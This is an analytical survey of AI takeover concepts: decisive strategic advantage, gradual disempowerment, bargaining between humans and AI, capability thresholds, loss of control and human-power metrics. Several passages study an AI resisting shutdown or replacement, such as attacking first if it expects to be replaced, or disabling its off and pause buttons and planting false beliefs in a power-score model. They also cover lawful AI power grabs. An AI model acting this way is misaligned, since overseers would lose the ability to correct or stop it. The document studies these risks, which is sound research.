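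States also look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners seldom serve as soldiers and mostly pay less tax than workers, but they vote, and democracies spend heavily on them. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway still needed its people to run most of its economy and staff its army. These cases are good evidence that institutions can outlast some of the needs that shaped them, but weaker evidence about how a state that needs nobody would behave, since no such state has ever existed.

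Well-aligned AI might help people keep control by advising them on how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would be enough, because a lobbyist's AI would still work for the lobbyist. But voters could also use AI that works for them, for example to explain what a complicated bill would do. How much this would help depends on whether voters' AI is nearly as good as the lobbyists'.

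*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead to a depression, or to the election of a government that closes data centres. In the growth example, closing the AI sector would cost 9% of output in year 10 but more than half in year 20, and few governments would survive a loss that large.

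### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could use the same route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could gain a DSA through growth alone, without threatening anyone or breaking international norms. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots do the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so growth may keep accelerating. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

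Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take k as 0.01 and two countries of sizes 2 and 1. They begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and just under 2. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before growth runs into physical limits.

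Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks AI could get the United States past half, since its share would reach about 70% if it rose as Britain's did in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

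Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to make discoveries, while followers can buy its products, take them apart and hire or bribe people who know how they work. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The most advanced robots could end up being made in Germany, by a factory following an American AI's instructions. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely come from an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

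On LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once only AI systems held the important knowledge, because there would be no employees to bribe. Even a small country might then outgrow everyone else, if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The claim about leaks is plausible for knowledge that stays in a data centre, but less so for robots and chips, because buyers can dismantle them.

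A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system. But a country that had reached 90% of world output by other means could secure that share before its rivals caught up.

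Forethought also finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow, but later found faster doubling more plausible.

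The analysis leaves out military force, so it doesn't show that the leader could complete the process before a rival attacked.

### Why an AI might prefer trade to war

War destroys things that both sides want. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree to the terms the war would produce and avoid its losses. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning them all in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and people expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both are better off with any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70. More generally, if p is the AI's chance of winning, and a and b are the AI's and people's losses from fighting as fractions of the resources, both are better off with any agreement that gives the AI a share between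 p − a and p + b.

A range like this exists even if the AI is very strong. With a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 85 from war, so people could avoid war by leaving it 90. Anyone who argues that an AI would take over therefore has to explain why the two sides would fail to agree, as well as why the AI would win.

Fearon's explanations for war apply well to AI. Each side may hide its strength. An AI that had found flaws in the electricity grid could not prove it without prompting engineers to fix them, so people might offer it too little. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the final say over whether to build a successor. Each side may also be unable to trust the other's promises, especially when power is shifting.

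Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance next year. The resources are worth 100 each year, and the result of a war this year holds for both years. If people fight now, by trying to shut the AI down, they expect 80 − 10 = 70 a year, or 140 in total. If they wait, they get at most 100 this year and 30 next year, because the AI could get 70 next year by fighting. Waiting therefore gives them at most 130, so they fight now.

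Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took nothing this year and 55 next year. People would have 145 instead of 140, and the AI would have 55 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war. But next year the AI could demand 70, and nobody could hold it to 55. An AI may have the same reason to attack first if it expects its developers to learn how to read its thoughts or replace it.

### Legal rights for AI

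In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law to make peace more attractive. At present, a company owns its AI and may delete it at any time. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, which gives the AI a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently.

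| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Laws against violence by AI would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it too fragile. Suppose humans who would otherwise attack agree to exploit the AIs less harshly. They must leave the AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to prefer this to ignoring the AIs. Both are possible with 5,000 to divide. If humans lost slightly more by attacking and only 3,999 remained, no division would work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would give up more the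 better they kept it.

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a successful attack. But an AI could sell a cancer treatment for computing time, and each such deal would make both sides better off. Over many years, the gains from trade could exceed anything either side could win by attacking. An AI that owned property could also lose it in court.

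Trade would do more to reduce the temptation to attack than the fear of being attacked. If it adds more than 2,000 to each side's score for peace and changes nothing else, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it scores 1,000 instead of 0. Peace is then possible, but it depends on each side's confidence that the other won't attack.

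Rapid shifts in power undermine that confidence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this danger makes promises of basic rights hard to believe, but argue that contracts avoid the problem because both sides gain from them. This seems too optimistic if the gains go mostly to one side. Property rights would let AI systems keep and reinvest what they earn, which is how the AI sector in the growth example grows from 1% to 99% of output. People who foresaw that outcome might attack early, however profitable the trade was.

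What the AI would do at the end is less clear. In year 40, the AI sector's annual output grows by more in two weeks than everyone else produces in a year, so the AI would lose little if trade stopped and gain little by seizing what people make. It would have a better reason to seize their land and energy, or to attack if people could still threaten it.

Comparative advantage can let people keep trading with an AI that is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. Suppose a robot can earn $500 an hour designing drugs, and a person takes twice as long as the robot to clean an office. The robot's owner is better off paying the person $20 an hour to clean than taking the robot away from its research. But if an extra robot costs $2 an hour to run, nobody will pay a person more than $1 an hour for the cleaning.

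Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI of moderate power, a range much like Bales's Goldilocks zone. An AI with a DSA would be too powerful to fall within that range, so the proposal covers only how to live with AI systems that don't yet have one.

### Gaining office and wealth lawfully

In a country that lets AI systems own companies and stand for office, AI systems could build profitable businesses, buy most of the land at fair prices, and win the presidency in an honest election. A takeover requires AI systems to actively seize power, and these systems would not obviously have done so.

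An AI president that leaves office when voters remove it after four years has not taken over, because people kept the power to change their minds. Most people would call it a takeover if the AI changed the electoral law so that it couldn't lose, even if parliament approved every step. Historians commonly call Adolf Hitler's rise a seizure of power, although he was lawfully appointed German chancellor in January 1933 and parliament voted that March to let his government make laws without it. Many Communist deputies had been arrested before the vote, and stormtroopers were in the building.

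A harder case is an AI that would leave office if asked, but governs a country where nobody else knows how to run the power stations. Voters keep it in office because they are afraid of the alternative. They have lost much of their control, but the AI seized it only if it planned their dependence rather than merely doing its job well. Election results would look the same either way, so people would need evidence of the AI's intentions to tell the difference.

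A lawful bid for power is also worth making at lower odds of success than an attack. An AI that loses an election or a takeover bid is about as well off as if it had never tried, and it could try again at the next election, so almost any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Safeguards designed to detect hacking or escape would not stop a lawful bid.

### The dispute of November 2026

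In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should willingly hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, transfer authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

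Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will push people aside. Ball thinks people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who shares this resignation. He said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived.

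Amodei replied the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

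Amodei's distinction is clear for a single decision, since a city can let AI drive its buses without letting AI govern it. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can lose control through tasks alone, because each task they hand over makes human work less necessary. Anthropic is itself an example. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company said that its AI, Claude, had written more than 90% of its codebase by September. Amodei acknowledged that AI's ability to develop stronger AI by itself might need limits.

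Supporters of handing more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, which people should use once statistics show they are safer. The comparison works for decisions with an agreed measure of success, such as the number of road deaths. It works less well for setting taxes or dividing land, where people disagree about what counts as success. Someone who regrets buying a self-driving car can also sell it, while handing over these larger decisions may be harder to reverse.

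On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI becomes compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Such a limit could make conquest by a superintelligence less likely. It would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since AI that was only as capable as people, but far cheaper, could still take most of their jobs.

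## Other concepts proposed in place of decisive strategic advantage

The concept of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) does not cover two dangers well. People could gradually lose their influence to cheap, obedient AI systems without anyone having a DSA, and an AI could kill millions of people and then lose. Writers have proposed several other concepts, ranging from ones about the skills an AI would need to ones about the goals that people can still achieve.

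### Crucial capabilities

Sotala argues that an AI needs only certain "crucial capabilities", not the superintelligence that Bostrom expected to produce a DSA. These are abilities that suffice for great harm, and Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. They could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, and full superintelligence, so an AI might be able to design a lethal virus without being able to do many ordinary jobs.

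An AI can be dangerous without being ahead in every dimension of intelligence, which answers people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. The argument also depends less on a single scenario if any one of several skills could be enough. If each of three skills has an independent 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. If a catastrophe required all three, the chance would be 0.1%.

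But an AI also needs access to the means of using its skills. An AI that can design a virus, for example, still needs a laboratory to make it. No one has a complete list of crucial capabilities, so an AI that lacks the known ones may still be dangerous. A crucial capability, like a major strategic advantage, may also let an AI do enormous damage without letting it govern anyone.

### Thresholds that companies can test

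The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies apply a similar idea. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI. These frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four thresholds:

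- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** AI could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** AI could stand in for the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely.
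- **Automated research.** AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

The research threshold comes closest to a DSA, because Anthropic set it partly out of concern that fast progress in the fields it covers could disrupt the global balance of power. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also cross it if automation appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brought what used to take two. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

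OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, also describes a specific skill. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026), Meta's approach to loss of control considers abilities such as autonomous AI research and recognising tests, while xAI's approach measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.

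Companies use skills like these because they can test for them. A company can give a model a network to break into and count how often it succeeds. It can't test for world domination this way, because the outcome depends on how governments and rival AI systems would respond, and a realistic test would itself be a catastrophe. A DSA would also be useless as a trigger for new safeguards, since an AI that had one could probably overcome them.

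Even these narrower thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic concedes that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Test results would have come late, because they show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the decision properly, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private. METR had calculated from the company's unpublished figures that progress was already 1.97 times the baseline. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

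Companies can respond to more capable AI by slowing down or by changing their rules. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, when Astra was approaching the Critical level. Its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

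Crossing a capability threshold is weak evidence about who would win a conflict. Astra meets OpenAI's Critical level but clearly doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. Conversely, a million cheap clerical systems might take most office jobs without crossing any threshold.

### The point of no return

A DSA may also be the wrong thing to watch for if people need to act long before an AI has one. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, proposes watching for the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. After that day, human action can no longer do much to change the outcome, even if AI systems don't rule anyone for years. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

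- A powerful AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak AI systems are making so much money that governments won't slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

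No AI needs a decisive strategic advantage in any of these cases. The concept is useful for planning because if a disaster will become unavoidable in five years, a career that takes ten years to produce results is a poor way to prevent it.

The weakness of the point of no return as a concept is that its date depends on who is acting and what they can do. A government that could close every data centre might still be able to prevent a takeover years after a small research institute had lost all its influence. Anyone making a claim about the point of no return therefore has to specify a group and its options, much as anyone making a claim about a DSA has to specify an opponent. People might also pass the point without noticing. Kokotajlo accepts that influence may be lost gradually over several years and that this may have begun already.

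### Catastrophe without a single winner

Carlsmith's 2021 argument does not depend on a DSA, because the failures of many AI systems could together disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith put less weight than some earlier writers on sudden jumps in ability, self-improving AI and scenarios in which one actor dominates the world.

These failures would be worse than ordinary accidents because the systems would resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Carlsmith is concerned about disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and he doesn't assume that people should always keep power.

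The claim that many failures would, in aggregate, totally disempower humanity needs more support. If 50 rogue systems each did $20 billion of damage, the total would be a trillion dollars, which is about what Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, but people might still be fully in charge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies another gap. Even if power would help AI systems achieve their goals, they must also care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in pursuing those goals.

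Permanence is hard to establish too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and notes that evidence for severe disruption doesn't establish any of the three. The paper defines people as permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way to recover their influence. For example, people in a country that lets AI run its ministries are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace the AI.

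*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a risk that doesn't require any AI to seek power. The usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, is an abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects. In the alternative, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from problems that researchers already study: unaccountable AI, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually.

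"Decisive" describes an event here, while in "DSA" it describes an advantage. An AI with a DSA could take over so slowly that no single event stood out as decisive.

Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose an electricity grid has 20 spare transformers, AI-assisted attacks destroy three a year and factories replace two. After ten years there are ten spares left, just enough to recover from a storm that destroys ten. A year later, the same storm would leave part of the country without power. If the factories replaced three a year, the attacks would never reduce the stock.

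Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical threshold lies. This is a serious gap, because without a threshold it is hard to tell a dangerous build-up of disruptions from a long list of unrelated problems.

Other work supports the general idea. Bales (2025) explores a related threat and considers the two accounts complementary, since they draw on different evidence. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. The author guesses that if artificial general intelligence turned out badly, it would happen this way. But the hot mess is partly a catch-all category, which helps make it likely.

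### Control as something people have

Chin and colleagues say that most discussions of losing control of AI never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. On this view, control is mainly about what people can do, and controlling other things is only a means to that. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

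Control has four requirements, which a city's water supply can illustrate:

1. **Setting goals.** The council must be able to decide how much water the city needs, and to change its mind.
2. **A working control loop.** Engineers must be able to measure the water, decide what to do and open or close the valves.
3. **Requisite variety.** They must have enough different responses to deal with whatever goes wrong, such as droughts and burst pipes.
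4. **Aligned goals.** The departments and contractors involved must not work against one another.

An AI could undermine any of these without gaining control itself. If a faulty AI sent the engineers false readings, the city could lose control of its water even though nobody else had gained it. A DSA concerns what its holder could do to others, so the concept doesn't cover such losses. The definition also allows for the opposite case, in which people can't direct an AI but still achieve everything they care about.

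Because the concept is so broad, loss of control becomes very common. Chin and colleagues accept that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that such losses have existed for a long time. A broken water meter and the fall of every government would both count. They therefore specify who has lost control and at what level, since a city can lose control of one pumping station and still supply its people with water. These details distinguish the cases but do not show which losses are catastrophic.

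### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to measure what people can do. Their measure roughly counts the goals a person can achieve, without guessing which of them the person has. An AI could be built to increase this score, whereas a DSA is hard to use as a design target.

To compute it, the robot lists possible goals, each of which is a set of situations that someone might want to reach. It then estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve goal g, allowing for human mistakes, habits and other people's behaviour. The person's power in bits is

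W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum covers all the goals on the list. Someone who can choose between two jobs and be sure of getting either has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. With four such jobs, she has 2 bits. Suppose instead that she must choose between two coin tosses, each of which gives her one of two jobs. She has half a chance at any of the four, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards reliable choices.

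The robot also has to combine different people's scores. In a simplified form, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/2^W, where W is a person's score in bits. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises her term to 1. The sum then exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains, so to the robot that gain can't justify her loss.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small simulated grid where a locked door kept a human from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the human's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because opening up new squares increased the human's power most. This is a proof of concept with one robot and one human, and it provides little evidence about how a far more capable AI would behave in a city.

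In their analysis of other situations, the robot would ask for confirmation before obeying some commands. In one minimal model with a human who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask twice. But it would generally disable a button that destroyed it, since it couldn't help anyone afterwards, and it might disable the pause button too if it considered itself very useful. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs led to better cooperation, or make discoveries that only it could understand and so become more powerful than the people it served. An AI could therefore have a DSA even when the score for human power is high.

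*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from conditions the measure should meet. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be. One condition is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so a dictator's power can't make up for what the subjects lose. The paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to a companion paper.

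The result still depends on the list of goals. Someone who can move anywhere gets 0 bits if the list counts "live abroad" as one goal, but 7 bits if it has a separate goal for each of 128 countries. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of power can predict every agent's choices points to the same difficulty, since any single score has to favour some kinds of influence over others.

### Four cases

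The table applies each concept to four cases: an AI suddenly seizes control of the world, AI businesses slowly displace people from the economy, an AI attack kills millions but fails, and a human group uses AI to seize one country.

| Concept | Sudden seizure by one AI | Slow economic displacement | Failed attack that kills millions | Human group seizes a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | The AI had one, unless it won by luck. | Perhaps nobody has one until late, if ever. | The AI probably lacked one, though a likely winner can be unlucky. | The group has power over one country, which is usually far from enough. |
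| Crucial capabilities | They identify the skills the AI used. | They miss it, because ordinary commercial skills are enough. | This is the case they fit best. | They apply if the group relied on AI for hacking or persuasion. |
| Point of no return | It may have passed years earlier. | It passes when people can no longer reverse the process, which is hard to date. | It has not passed if the survivors can still prevent another attack. | It may have passed for the country's citizens but not for the world. |
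| Carlsmith's disempowerment | It applies if nearly everyone loses power permanently. | It applies only if AI systems seek power in unintended ways. | The AI sought power, but humanity kept it. | It doesn't apply, because people still rule. |
| Accumulative risk | It fits badly, because one event does the damage. | It applies if the losses make society fragile enough to collapse. | The attack is one disruption among many, or the final shock. | The coup weakens institutions and may make later shocks worse. |
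| Loss of control | People lose control at the highest level. | People lose it by degrees, even if every AI is obedient. | The victims lose control, but the survivors may keep most of theirs. | The citizens lose control and the group gains it. |
| Human power score | It falls sharply, unless the AI leaves people many choices. | It may rise while goods get cheaper, then fall. | It falls only if the dead stay in the sum with no power. | It falls, because the rulers' gains count for little. |
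| Company thresholds | The AI should have crossed some beforehand. | The AI might not cross any. | Tests for weapons or hacking skills might have given warning. | They cover the AI's skills, and safeguards against insiders might help. |

The entry about the dead shows a problem with the human power score. Each person adds a positive amount to a sum that the robot tries to keep small, so the robot would do better by removing someone from the sum. To prevent this, a designer would have to keep counting people who had died. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large applications could raise questions about population ethics and about who counts as human.

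Company frameworks address human plotters to some extent. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from using AI to cause catastrophic harm. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone.

### The case for keeping DSA

The best reason to keep the concept of a DSA is that it marks the point after which people who discover that an AI is dangerous will probably fail to stop it, whatever they try. Before that point, they have a reasonable chance of stopping it by cutting its power, retraining it or fighting it.

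Two countries could both have AI systems making most decisions, and their people could be equally rich, healthy and free to travel. In one, parliament could dismiss the AI tomorrow, but in the other the AI could defeat any attempt to dismiss it, though nobody has tried. The two AIs might have the same skills and get the same scores on company tests, because the countries differ only in the switches, guards and independent systems around the AI. Scores of human power, which count the goals people can achieve, might differ by one goal in thousands, and there may have been no disruptions to add up in either country. Yet only people in the first country can correct a mistake about the AI's goals.

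Resistance rarely becomes useless all at once. An AI's chance of winning could rise from 40% to 95% over several years, and any line drawn between those figures would be somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of the point of no return and most company thresholds. But a vague boundary can still separate clear cases, such as the two countries.

A more serious limitation is that people can lose the ability to resist without anyone else gaining a DSA, for instance if they come to depend on competing AI businesses that no government can close without doing too much harm. Watching for a DSA would give no warning of this. It would be more useful to measure what people can still do, including whether they could manage without the AI.
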